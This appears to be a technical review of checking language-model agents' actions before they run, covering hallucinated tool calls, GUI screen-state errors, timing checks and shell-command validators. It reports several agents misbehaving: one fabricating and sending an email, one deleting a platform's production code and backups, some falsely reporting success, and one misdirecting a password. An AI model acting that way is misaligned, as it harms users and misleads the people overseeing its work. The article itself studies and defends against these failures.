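# Verifying the actions of language-model agents before execution

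## What a check before execution can decide

A language-model agent is a language model that reads part of an environment (such as a web page, a file system, or a shop's order database), chooses an action, and passes that action to software that carries it out. The action may be a shell command, a call to a tool (a function the software provides), a file edit, a click, or a keystroke. Verification before execution means testing each proposed action before it takes effect, so that mistaken ones can be stopped.

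*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one such mistake. An agent in a simulated workplace had to write to several employees about their invalid passwords. It wrote to Mike Chen, then tried to switch to Mark Johnson's chat with a malformed click. The click failed, so the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. The chat program accepted the message because the message box existed and the text was valid input.

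### The agent loop

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for the loop. The agent starts from the user's instruction, *u*. At step *t* the model draws an action aₜ from a probability distribution π(· | cₜ₋₁), where the context cₜ₋₁ = (u, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁) holds the instruction and every earlier action and observation. Software executes aₜ and returns an observation oₜ. Both join the context, and the model draws the next action.

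The context contains only what earlier observations showed of the environment. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the true state of the environment from the agent's belief state, which the agent updates as observations come in. The interface state is what is true of the screen, file system or service when the action would run. In the password case, the agent believed that Mark's chat was open, but Mike's was open in the interface state.

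A pre-execution check runs after the model samples an action aₜ and before the action is executed. The checker, which may be a short program or another model, receives the proposed action and whatever it can read of the context and the environment. It then allows the action, blocks it or returns a warning. If it blocks the action, the reason is usually added to the context and the model proposes something else. To save effort, Oh and colleagues withhold only writes, the actions that change the environment, and let reads run as usual.

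### Three kinds of hallucinated action

A hallucinated action relies on a target, argument or fact that neither the environment nor the instructions support. In the simplest case, the target does not exist. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that clicks element 339 when the button's identifier is a339. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) gives the example of a model that has a tool for deleting files but calls one named "wipe_disk", which nobody registered. How often models make such calls depends heavily on the software around them. Iyer tested ten models with prompts designed to provoke errors. The models made 34 calls to fabricated tools when they wrote their calls as unconstrained text, but only 3 when the interface restricted their output to the declared tools.

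An argument that no source supplied is harder to spot, because the target is real. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case from a manufacturing platform in which a user asked about defect trends at the bonding station. The agent, which ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, queried the data with an identifier it had made up, and the query matched zero rows. The agent took the empty result to mean that nothing had failed and told the user that quality at the station was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. In a controlled experiment with tools that accepted any text as a parameter, the model fabricated 43 per cent of the identifier values across 72 calls. A checker that inspects only writes would have let the bonding-station query through, because it was a read.

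*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) measured the same fault in nine open-weight models, each small enough to run on a single graphics card, using 157 imaging and biomedical tools. None of the models called a nonexistent tool, though three used argument names that the tool did not declare. Invented values were far more common, appearing in 5.5 to 19.7 per cent of calls depending on the model and its settings. When a request left out a required value, models made one up in 62.1 per cent of cases under the worst setting and 27.6 per cent under the most accurate. Many of the invented values were file paths or options that the user had never mentioned, and some of these may have been harmless defaults. The count also misses genuine values put in the wrong place, because it treated any value that appeared in the request as supported.

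Larger models can also act on hallucinated information. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that when testers asked the model to forward a missing email, it occasionally made one up and sent it.

The password message is a different kind of error, in which the agent chose a real target because of a false belief. Mike's chat existed, and the agent had good reason to send the message. The agent was wrong only about what was on the screen, and the text of the action does not show this mistake.

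Not every bad action is a hallucinated one. An agent that deletes a colleague's files because its user told it to has invented nothing, and neither has one that obeys text an attacker planted in a web page. Permissions and sandboxes are the usual defences against such actions. A poor choice based on sound information isn't a hallucination either. Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. They attribute the agent's malformed click to limited knowledge of how web pages work. The agent hallucinated one step later, when it was looking at Mike's chat and acted as though it were Mark's.

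Other studies define hallucination differently. Lin and colleagues count "fictitious or erroneous operations" at any stage of an agent's work, which includes many ordinary errors. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels a whole run as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the correct one, and its categories include failing to call a tool that the task needed. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on errors that pass format checks and let the agent continue. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through business software, has separate labels for invented parameter values, fabricated state and nonexistent endpoints (addresses at which a service accepts requests). It also has a label for agents that claim to have done something they never did, which is a false report rather than an action. A per-call rate from one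 study therefore can't be compared with a per-run rate from another, even if both are called hallucination rates.

### Can it run, is it permitted, is it wanted?

A checker may try to determine whether a proposed action can run as written, whether it complies with a stated rule, or whether it is what the user wants.

Checking whether an action can run mostly means looking things up, such as whether a program exists, whether a tool takes an argument of a given name, or whether a piece of text appears in a file. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a checker for shell commands and code edits that deliberately tests only whether the action as written can take effect validly and unambiguously, not whether the intended change is a good one.

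Someone has to write the rules that a checker applies. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) includes a rule for a customer-service agent that requires the checker to reject any tool that updates the database until the customer's identity is confirmed. Tools that search for a customer always pass, since the agent needs them to establish identity. To apply such a rule, the checker needs information about the state of the conversation, which a list of tools doesn't contain.

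Suppose a customer has two pending orders, one for headphones and one for a keyboard, and asks the agent to cancel the headphones. The agent confirms her identity but mixes up the order numbers and proposes to cancel the keyboard. The cancellation tool exists, and the order number is well formed and belongs to one of her pending orders. The action also satisfies the identity rule, so it passes both checks and the agent cancels the wrong order.

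Iyer argues formally that a checker that reads only tool declarations cannot reject a call whose arguments belong to another tool if they also fit the declaration of the tool the agent named, because the call is identical to one intended for that tool. Oh and colleagues go further and argue that looking for evidence that an action is right is a weak way to check it, since a wrong action often passes every such check.

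One way to check an action against what the user wants is to turn the user's request into a rule. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) does this for phone apps. Given an instruction to book film M at 7 pm, a language model writes a rule that the booking screen must show title M and time 7 pm before the agent may book. Comparing the screen with the rule is then mechanical, but someone still has to check whether the rule matches what the user meant. *Think Before You Act* (2026) instead uses exact checks for facts about the state of the tools and a second model that gives probabilities for matters that depend on the conversation.

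### Why the check comes first, and what that costs

Lee and colleagues note that checks are considerably more accurate after an action has run, because the new screen or file can be inspected. But these checks are useless for a payment or a message, which nobody can take back. An agent can also do damage too quickly for anyone watching to step in. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, a coding agent deleted the production code and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. When asked why, the agent replied that it had "guessed instead of verifying", though a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused it.

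Later checks can also miss the damage. Althoubi points out that a test suite passes if no test covers the part of the file that the agent corrupted. A reviewing model may overlook a subtly wrong edit.

The drawback of checking an action before execution is that the checker must predict its effect. This is trivial for a shell command that names a missing program, but it may be very hard for a tap on a button marked "Confirm". Lee and colleagues observe that predicting what an action will do can be as difficult as choosing it. Their system avoids this prediction by having app developers add code that reports the state change an action would cause.

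The checker's errors also accumulate over a task. If it wrongly blocks 5 per cent of correct actions, and these errors are independent, the chance that it allows all twenty actions in a task of twenty correct actions is only 36 per cent (0.95²⁰).

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses the term runtime verification for checking each action just before it runs. It distinguishes this from checking a complete plan before any of it runs and from auditing the record afterwards. Checking the plan can catch a bad sequence of actions in advance, but it isn't possible for an agent that decides each step after seeing the result of the last, because that agent has no complete plan to check.

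### Measuring a checker

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. The checker blocks some actions and approves others. When it lacks the evidence to decide, it abstains and lets the action run unverified.

| | Blocked | Abstained, so it ran | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 80 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Correct actions | 45 | 55 | 800 | 900 |

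Recall is the share of wrong actions that the checker catches, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of correct actions that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged actions that were wrong, here 80 of 125, or 64 per cent. Precision drops when wrong actions are rarer, even if the checker stays the same.

These figures don't show what happened to the 20 wrong actions that ran. Suppose 6 of them returned an error and changed nothing. These are clean failures, after which the agent can tell that the action did not apply and try again. The other 14 took effect wrongly and raised no error, so they are silent failures. Althoubi's example of a silent failure is an edit meant to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has since shifted by one line, so the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

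All 125 blocked actions count as clean failures, including the 45 that were correct, because blocking a correct action forces a retry but leaves the environment unchanged. Althoubi's safety measure is the share of actions allowed by the checker that failed silently, which was 14 of 875, or 1.6 per cent.

If the same checker blocked every action on which it abstained, its recall would rise to 85 per cent, but its false positive rate would more than double, to 11 per cent. Whether five more catches are worth 55 more false alarms depends on what the actions do, and for bank transfers the trade is probably worthwhile.

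### Specifications and proofs

A specification states precisely, in logic or code, what an action or a sequence of actions must satisfy. The identity rule, for example, can be specified as "in a sequence of actions, every database update must come after a confirmation of identity." Dantas and colleagues write π ⊨ φ to mean that the plan π, a sequence of actions, satisfies the property φ, but Oh and colleagues use π for the model's distribution.

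Formal verification proves mathematically that a system satisfies its specification in every case the proof covers, including cases nobody thought to test. Testing checks only some of those cases. A language model may produce different actions from the same input, but a proof about the checker can hold whichever action the model produces.

A checker is sound relative to a specification if every action it allows satisfies that specification. Its recall is then 100 per cent for violations of the specification and unknown for other errors. A checker is complete if it allows every action that satisfies the specification, so its false positive rate against the specification is zero. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that blocks every action is sound and one that allows every action is complete.

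Iyer's checker is both sound and complete, provided that the list of tools is correct. It rejects every call that names an unregistered tool, uses an undeclared argument, omits a required one or supplies a value of the wrong type, and it accepts every well-formed call. Iyer concedes that this is true almost by definition, since a well-formed call is exactly one that the checker accepts. The cancelled keyboard order is well formed in that sense. In the 38 studies they surveyed, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound and complete and also handled long tasks, preserved the meaning of the original requirement and left the agent able to finish its work.

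## When the agent's picture of the screen is wrong

An agent that works through a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that people use, receives the screen as a screenshot, a text listing of its elements, or both. The listing gives each element's type, text and often its position. Browsers keep such a listing as the document object model (DOM), a tree with a node for every part of the page. Phones and desktops offer an accessibility tree, which exists mainly for screen readers. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source GUI agents and found that 58 per cent used screenshots alone, 15 per cent used text listings alone and 27 per cent combined them.

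A screenshot shows only what is scrolled into view, and it doesn't show which window will receive a click. Shao and colleagues describe a user who asked UI-TARS-desktop, a desktop agent, to send a greeting on WhatsApp. While working, the program shrinks its window to a small transparent panel on top of the desktop. The agent typed the greeting and tried to click the send button, which it could see through the panel, but the panel received the click and the message wasn't sent.

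A structured listing of the screen's elements can also be wrong. It may include elements that do not appear on the screen, known as ghost nodes. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of Android screens in which human annotators checked the listings and found that 10.6 per cent of nodes had no valid visual counterpart and 37.4 per cent of screens had at least one such node. The listing can also be older than the screenshot. If a price on the page changes after the software reads the DOM but before it captures the image, the listing will show the old price. Both the listing and the screenshot can become outdated while the model decides what to do.

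### Collecting 335 failures

Shao and colleagues started from about 2,000 GitHub bug reports for their 40 applications. Keyword filters, a language-model classifier and a manual review reduced these to 208 candidates, half of them closed and half still open. The researchers looked for confirmation of the closed reports in the discussions and code fixes. They derived 62 tasks from the open reports and ran each one 20 times, because an agent may act differently on every run. This gave 99 confirmed defects. They then searched for each defect in the other 39 applications and counted every further case they could reproduce, which brought the total to 335.

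The paper classifies each of the 335 failures by the earliest point in the agent loop at which something went wrong. Of these, 88 began in observation, 104 in planning, 82 in execution and 61 in feedback to the agent. In 119 of the 335, the agent behaved wrongly and no error stopped it.

The 88 observation defects divide as follows. The failure counts are worked out from the per-application averages in the study.

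| Observation defect | Applications affected | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation hallucination | 13 | 35 | A phone agent taps an element number that is not on its list |
| Target grounding error | 15 | 39 | A desktop agent confuses taskbar icons with browser launchers |
| State exposure gap | 7 | 14 | A screenshot does not show which window will take the click |

Observation hallucination comes in two forms. In a phantom-target case, the agent acts on something that isn't there. In a fake-success case, the software accepts that a task is complete without any evidence. The web agent gemini-browser, for example, reported saving a file when it had written nothing. An existence test helps with both, but the checker has to look for the target before the tap and for the saved file before it accepts the agent's final report.

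The study found that 26 per cent of the collected failures began with observation, but its data can't be used to calculate a failure rate per action, such as how many clicks in a thousand miss their target. Bug reports record failures and leave out the clicks that worked, and the search across applications was meant to find more instances of known failures. Even the 62 tasks were ones on which somebody had already reported trouble.

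Shao and colleagues trace these failures to the software between the model and the screen. A model can also misread an accurate screenshot. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.4-mini's failures on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and found misreadings in 73.1 per cent of them, such as identifying a dialog as open when it was not. Another model labelled the failures and could give each one several labels, so a misreading did not necessarily cause the task to fail.

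### AppAgent's tap on element 70

AppAgent operates phone apps by numbering the elements it detects on the screen. The model replies with a command such as tap(12), and the software looks up element 12 in its list. In the phantom-target case that Shao and colleagues report, the software had detected 66 elements, but the model proposed tap(70). The lookup failed with an IndexError, which Python raises when a program requests a position beyond the end of a list.

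The missing test is a range check. Let *N* be the number of elements in the current list and *k* the number the model proposes. If the numbering starts at 1, the checker should allow the tap only when *k* is a whole number and 1 ≤ *k* ≤ *N*. Here *N* is 66 and *k* is 70, so the checker blocks the tap, sends the agent the valid range of 1 to 66, and lets it choose again. The agent then gets a rejection it can respond to instead of a program error, and the test needs no model call.

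The lower limit on element numbers matters as well, because Python counts negative list positions back from the end. If the software subtracts 1 to convert element numbers into list positions, tap(0) becomes position −1 and presses the last element on the screen without raising an error.

A valid element number can still be the wrong one. The call tap(58) goes through even if the intended element is 48, or if the screen has scrolled since the software made the list and number 58 now belongs to a different button.

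### When pixels and structure disagree

An agent that receives both a screenshot and the interface's underlying structure must choose which to follow when they differ. Zhang and colleagues tested which one models follow, using 735 questions about real web, phone and desktop screens. Each question is about one fact of the interface state, such as the text on a highlighted control. In the main condition, the screenshot shows the true value and the structure gives a different one. On one web page, for example, the control reads "Reservations" in the screenshot but "Budget Truck" in the edited DOM.

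The model also answers from the screenshot alone, which separates models that cannot read the control from those that read it correctly and then go with the structure anyway. Let *C* be the set of questions that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone, ŷᵢ its answer to question *i* when it has both pictures, and bᵢ the value in the structure. The perception-fusion gap is then

PFG = (1/|*C*|) · Σᵢ∈*C* 1[ŷᵢ = bᵢ],

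where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of correctly read questions on which the model switches to the structure's wrong value.

The seven models answered between 85 and 93 per cent of 120 questions about web text correctly from the screenshot. Their gaps ranged from 30 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 75 per cent for InternVL3-8B, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4 at 51 per cent. Two people who saw the same screenshots and listings chose the structure's value only 3 per cent of the time on a sample of 120 questions from all three platforms.

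Edited listings might be stranger than what agents meet in practice, so Zhang and colleagues also collected 225 disagreements from 38 live websites without changing anything. When the structure held a description worded differently from the visible text, the four open-weight models followed it at most 8 per cent of the time. When it held an outdated value of the field in question, such as a ticker that had since changed, they followed it in 38 to 88 per cent of cases. This range is rough because only 42 questions, from 11 sites, involved outdated values. On phone screens, three of the four models reported ghost nodes as visible in 75 to 99 per cent of cases. The fourth, Qwen3-VL-30B, did so in only 19 per cent, but it followed outdated web text 76 per cent of the time.

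After testing the agent with questions, the researchers tested its clicks. They swapped the target's text with that of another element in the list, left the screenshot and all positions unchanged, and told the agent to click the element with a given label. They did this in MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, and in AndroidWorld, which runs standard phone apps.

| Model | Names its target by | Web: right when pictures agree | Web: wrong when they disagree | Phone: right when pictures agree | Phone: wrong when they disagree |
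|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | List number | 99% | 96–100% | 95% | 91–98% |
| OS-Atlas-7B (specialised) | List number | 99% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| UGround-7B (specialised) | Coordinate | 94% | 5% | 77% | 36% |
| Aguvis-7B (specialised) | Coordinate | 89% | 11% | 80% | 20% |

Specialised training does not explain the split, since OS-Atlas was built for GUI work and did as badly as the general models. The difference comes from how the agent names its target. Zhang and colleagues kept one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and changed only the form of its answer. On phone screens it followed the wrong text in 11 per cent of cases when it answered with a coordinate, 90 per cent with a list number and 98 per cent with a text label. But using coordinates does not solve the problem. Even when the structure matched the screen, the model missed 43 per cent of its targets with coordinates, against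 4 per cent with list numbers. When the structure listed an element that was not on the screen, the model still produced a click for it 84 per cent of the time.

Most of these models are small, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and newer systems may do better. In a separate click test on 120 mismatches, gpt-5.4 chose the wrong element in a little under half and reported no match in the rest, which is much safer than a wrong click. All the error rates apply only when a mismatch is present, so they do not measure how often an agent encounters one.

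A wrong click is hard to undo. In web tasks that needed two or more clicks, Zhang and colleagues introduced a mismatch at the first step only and kept every later picture accurate. When the agent followed the wrong text at that step, it failed the task 97 to 100 per cent of the time.

### A prompt, a certificate and a gate

Zhang and colleagues compared three remedies on the same clicks. The simplest is a prompt that tells the agent to trust the pixels over the structure. The second, a certificate check, cuts the proposed element out of the screenshot, uses a model to judge whether the pixels show what the agent is looking for, and blocks the click if they don't. The third, the consistency gate, runs the same check, but after a mismatch it searches the other elements on the screen for one whose pixels do match and clicks that one instead.

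The figures below are for the web tasks and cover four open-weight models.

| Remedy | Task error, swapped text | Clicks on the wrongly labelled element | Clicks on a stale node | Swapped-text actions blocked | Extra queries per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96–100% | 93–98% | 69–95% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 95–100% | 92–97% | 63–95% | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate | 96–100% | 22–38% | 0 | 59–77% | 1 |
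| Gate | 56–75% | 28–43% | 3–7% | 0 | 1.8–2.0 |

The prompt's results show the value of testing actions rather than answers. When gpt-5.4 only had to say what was on the screen, a similar instruction cut its perception-fusion gap from 51 to 5 per cent. This kind of instruction had almost no effect on clicks, because an agent that must reply with a list number still has to take that number from the faulty list.

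The certificate stopped every click on a stale node and 59 to 77 per cent of the clicks proposed in the swapped-text condition. Nearly all the clicks in that condition were wrong, so the share blocked is close to the certificate's recall. The task error did not change, because a refused click leaves the task undone. The certificate also refused correct clicks. When pixels and structure agreed, it raised the error rate to between 6 and 10 per cent on the web tasks and as high as 48 per cent on the phone screens, where the undefended general models had erred about 5 per cent of the time.

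The gate was the only remedy that increased the number of tasks completed. More than half of its web clicks still failed under swapped text, and 68 to 94 per cent failed on the crowded phone screens, with 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries per action. The gate also relies on the listed positions, so it cannot correct a position that is listed wrongly.

For a payment or a message, the certificate looks like the better choice because a refusal means no click is made, while the gate substitutes another click that may also be wrong. The gate makes more sense where a bad click is easy to reverse. Both methods, like the learned judges of clicks discussed later, depend on a model reading a small part of the screen correctly.

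### What a check against the interface state should test

Much of this checking can be done without a model. Playwright, a browser automation tool, runs fixed tests before it clicks. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, the target's description must match exactly one element, and that element must be visible, stationary, enabled and not covered by another. If the tests don't pass within a time limit, the click fails with an error.

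The failures described above suggest the following sequence for an agent's checker.

1. **Existence.** Look up the target in a new reading of the screen and not in the list the model saw. Exactly one element should match. If the listing may contain ghost nodes, the pixels should show the element too.
2. **Bounds.** A list number must fall within the list, and a coordinate must fall inside the target's present outline, measured on the real screen. Clevrr-Computer, one of the agents that Shao and colleagues studied, always tells its model that the screen is 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever its actual size.
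3. **Visibility.** The element must be on the screen and uppermost at the point of the click. This test would have caught the panel over the WhatsApp send button. It can also misfire. The web agent LaVague rejected a usable element because something covered its centre, although other parts were free to click.
4. **Enabled state.** The element must be ready for input. A greyed-out button fails this test, and so does a text field that isn't active. AppAgent's typing tool entered text before it had activated the chat field.
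5. **Freshness.** The element's text, type and position should match what the agent saw when it chose the action. If they don't, the agent needs the new screen before it decides again.

The misdirected password in *MIRAGE-Bench* would pass all five tests, even the freshness test, because Mike's chat had not changed since the agent was shown it. A checker could not stop that message without information about who it was meant for. The five tests also do not establish what a click will do.

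### Between the check and the click

The screen can change after the checker reads it and before the agent's click lands. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 6.51 seconds from observation to action on OSWorld. A checker that reuses the agent's screenshot can't detect changes during that interval. Taking a new screenshot shortens the unprotected period to the time needed to run the check and deliver the click.

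Most changes in that interval are harmless, so a checker that blocks on any change will raise mostly false alarms. In Su and colleagues' runs with the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash, something on the screen changed noticeably before 17.4 per cent of steps, but the area around the target changed before only 1.2 per cent of actions that had a target. Su and colleagues saw the effect of such false alarms when they reproduced PUSV, an earlier method that takes one new screenshot before each click and cancels the click if the target area or more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels elsewhere have changed. The check took 1.4 seconds per click on OSWorld. On web pages that keep changing, it lowered the agent's success rate from 39.5 to 33.3 per cent, largely because live dashboards refresh constantly.

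Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch, uses a small model that monitors the screen continuously. Just before a click, the model checks whether the target is still there, has changed in a way that matters, looks disabled or is covered by anything new. These checks take about a quarter of a second. In one colour-matching game, the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce a click, and NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have hit the wrong colour. Success on the changing pages rose to 44.2 per cent, though results varied by four or five points between runs and a smaller agent did not improve. Without the cancellations, the share of clicks whose target had changed rose from 3.6 to 15.9 per cent. On the mostly static OSWorld tasks, NightWatch cancelled only about three actions per hundred tasks.

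Blocking an outdated click causes a delay, because the model has to decide again while the screen keeps changing. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, measured the effect with a 27-billion-parameter model that had to click a drifting balloon. At 2 pixels per second, the original click hit in all 100 trials. When the software detected the movement and restarted the model, every trial failed because the second decision took too long. At 4 pixels per second, both approaches failed every time. Keeping the original decision and updating only the coordinates from the latest screenshot worked at both speeds, and the update took about a thousandth of a second.

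With the same update, clicks on a "Continue" button that a banner had pushed down the page went from 0 successes in 100 trials to 100. Restarting worked nearly as well when the screen changed only once, succeeding in 99 of 100 trials with a balloon that made a single jump. However, the updates were written for each task, and they help only if the same action is still appropriate. In Chen and Wang's trading task, a signal to buy changes to a signal to sell, so an agent with corrected coordinates would still place the wrong order.

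The signal can also reverse after the agent commits the order but before the application receives it. Chen and Wang call an action invalidated if it was right when the agent committed it but wrong when it arrived. A faster check makes this rarer, but only the application can rule it out, by testing the condition when it receives the action.

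## Deterministic checks on shell commands and code edits

Shell commands and file edits are easier to check than clicks. A short program can check whether `grep` is installed or whether a file contains a certain line, without needing a model to read a screenshot. Such a check is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same environment always gets the same verdict. Althoubi built such checks for both commands and edits and measured what they catch.

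### Three tests for a command

Althoubi's command checker applies three tests before a command runs.

1. **Syntax.** `bash -n` makes the shell parse the command without running it. An unclosed quotation mark fails this test.
2. **Program.** `which` searches the folders where the shell looks for programs. A call to `grepp` fails because no such program exists.
3. **Flags.** A flag is an option such as `-r` or `--recursive`. The checker collects a tool's flags from its help text and manual page, then tests whether each flag in the command belongs to that set. It keeps separate sets for subcommands, since `git commit` and `git push` take different flags. If the documentation yields no flags at all, the checker abstains and the command runs.

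The checker can take almost three seconds to read a tool's help text for the first time, but after that a typical check takes under three milliseconds.

The shell would reject many bad commands anyway, with an error the agent can read. Checking in advance matters when part of a command takes effect before the error appears. If an agent runs `sortt names.txt > sorted.txt`, the shell empties any existing `sorted.txt` before it finds that `sortt` doesn't exist. In a script, it may run the first four lines before it reaches a syntax error in the fifth. Most tools refuse an invented flag, but Althoubi warns that a command with a wrong flag may also do something subtly different from what the agent intended.

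None of the three tests checks a command's other arguments, so `cat reports/summary.txt` passes even if the folder `reports` does not exist. Althoubi suggests extending the method to check that paths exist but did not test this.

### A benchmark made mostly of broken commands

The valid commands in the benchmark come from tldr-pages, a volunteer-maintained collection of example commands. Althoubi kept 1,986 of them, covering 482 tools installed on one Linux machine, then altered commands to produce 1,986 invalid ones in each of four categories: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invented long flag (with two dashes) and an invented short flag (with one). The benchmark has 9,930 commands in total, and four fifths are invalid.

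| Tests applied | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 25.5% | 0 |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0 |
| Syntax, program and long flags | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, with selective abstention | 95.8% | 7.0% |

Althoubi calls the syntax and program tests an exact core. They caught every invalid command in their two categories, which make up half of all the errors, and raised no false alarms. These perfect scores follow from how Althoubi built the benchmark. The tests that confirmed the invalid commands in these two categories were `which` and `bash -n`, the same programs that the checker runs, although Althoubi describes the tests as independent of the checker. The valid commands had also passed a filter that required their programs to exist.

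Checking that a command parses and that its program exists has a sound basis, because a shell can't run the command otherwise. Althoubi lists some exceptions. `bash -n` rejects an incomplete fragment, which matters if an agent sends a long command in pieces. `which` misses aliases, shell functions and programs in folders that the agent added to the search path during its session. A deployed checker should abstain in these cases.

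The figure of one half depends on the mix of errors, because two of the four equal categories are errors that the core detects by definition. The core would catch a much smaller share of the errors from a model that mostly invented flags. The flag test caught 91.6 per cent of invented flags. Althoubi attributes the misses to gaps in the documentation, since the checker accepts any flag for the roughly 9 per cent of tools that yielded no flags.

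### Flags missing from the help text

All 198 false alarms came from the flag test. In each case the tool accepts the flag, but Althoubi's software failed to extract it from the documentation. The false alarms were spread over 95 tools, with at most eight per tool.

About 30 per cent of the false alarms involved a single dash followed by several characters, which can be read in two ways. The `-la` in `ls -la` combines two flags, `-l` and `-a`, while the `-name` in `find . -name` is a single flag. Help text often doesn't make clear which reading is right, so the selective version of the checker abstains on every flag of this form. This lowered the false positive rate from 10.0 to 7.0 per cent.

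Recall stayed at 95.8 per cent, but only because the benchmark contains no invented flags of this form. The selective checker would miss a typo such as `find . -nmae`, and the experiment can't measure how often models make such mistakes. The remaining false alarms involve one-letter flags and flags with two dashes, where the checker still treats a flag's absence from its list as evidence against the command.

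### When bad commands are rare

On the benchmark, 98 per cent of the selective checker's alarms are correct. This precision would be lower if fewer commands were wrong. If *p* is the share of commands that are invalid, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then the precision is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With a recall of 95.8 per cent and a false positive rate of 7.0 per cent, 10,000 commands give the following results.

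| Share of commands invalid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the benchmark) | 7,664 | 140 | 98% |
| 35.9% | 3,439 | 449 | 88% |
| 1% | 96 | 693 | 12% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 700 | 0.7% |

If 1 per cent of an agent's commands were invalid, only about one alarm in eight would be correct, because every 10,000 commands would include only 100 invalid ones and 9,900 valid ones that could trigger false alarms.

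Measured error rates for real agents vary widely. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, tested the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 995 tasks from four benchmarks. On each benchmark, fewer than one command in 2,000 failed with a recognisable error about syntax, a missing program, a path, a permission or an argument. The rules for recognising an error were narrow, and the test covered one model in one agent program. Mistakes about the state of the system looked more common. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash reviewed passages from its own runs that might contain such mistakes, it found a consequential one in 8 to 23 per cent of the passages it could decide, depending on the benchmark.

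*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) reported the 35.9 per cent figure, which is the share of commands that were invalid when a model tried to break into a test network using security tools with convoluted option syntax. The model invented parameters, such as `--dev eth1` to choose a network card. The study's definition of invalid is broader than Althoubi's because it includes programs that waited for input until they timed out, which none of the three tests would detect.

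Althoubi's evidence on real model output consists of 42 commands, all valid, from a Claude model whose version was not recorded. This result is compatible with a true error rate from zero to about 7 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At 7 per cent, roughly half of the alarms would be correct. The sample cannot be used to estimate recall, because it contains no errors.

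Althoubi's proposed gate blocks a command that fails the syntax or program test, but only warns about a suspicious flag and lets the command run. Within the limits of the exact core, the gate therefore never blocks a valid command. If 1 per cent of commands were invalid, with the same mix of errors as in the benchmark, the gate would block 50 of 10,000 commands, all of them invalid. It would also issue 739 warnings, of which 46 would be correct.

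Blocking commands based on those 739 suspicions would do more harm than wasting a few steps. When a genuine flag is missing from the help text, every retry would be blocked too, so the agent could never use that flag. When the flag is invented, letting the command run often does little harm, because the tool will usually reject it. Althoubi didn't measure how agents respond to warnings, but an agent that sees about fifteen false warnings for every correct one might abandon valid flags or learn to ignore the warnings.

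### Valid commands that do the wrong thing

A command can pass every check and still be the wrong one. For example, if the folders `build` and `builds` both exist, an agent might run `rm -r builds` when it should have deleted `build`.

Quoting errors are harder to spot because even the intention behind the command is right. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 56 small command-line tasks and compared the final state of the files with the state each task required. One task asks for a file whose text includes the word "date" between two backticks, which tell a shell to run whatever is between them. If an `echo` command puts this text in double quotes, the shell runs the program `date` and writes today's date into the file instead. The command's syntax is valid, `echo` exists, and there are no flags to check. Between 23 and 47 per cent of the failed runs ended with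 exit status zero, which signals success.

The risk grows when a command passes through a second shell, as when an agent uses `ssh` to run something on another machine. Li and colleagues replayed commands that models had written for direct execution inside one extra layer of double quotes. The commands were well formed as written, but the extra layer reduced their success rate by 55 to 73 percentage points in all eight model configurations. ShellCheck, a program that looks for common mistakes in shell scripts, flagged 34.6 per cent of the commands that failed only because of the extra layer and 11.4 per cent of those that still worked.

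The loss disappeared when the software escaped the special characters as it added the extra layer. A checker should therefore test the text that the final shell will receive, which may differ from what the model produced. If the final shell is on another machine, the checker also has to look for the program there.

### Quoting the code or naming the line

When an agent edits a file, it must say what to change and where. Content-anchored formats locate the change by quoting existing code. A search/replace edit contains the text to remove and its replacement. A unified diff, the format version-control software uses to display changes, also includes a few unchanged lines on either side. Location-anchored formats instead use a position, such as "lines 40 to 52", or the name of a function to replace.

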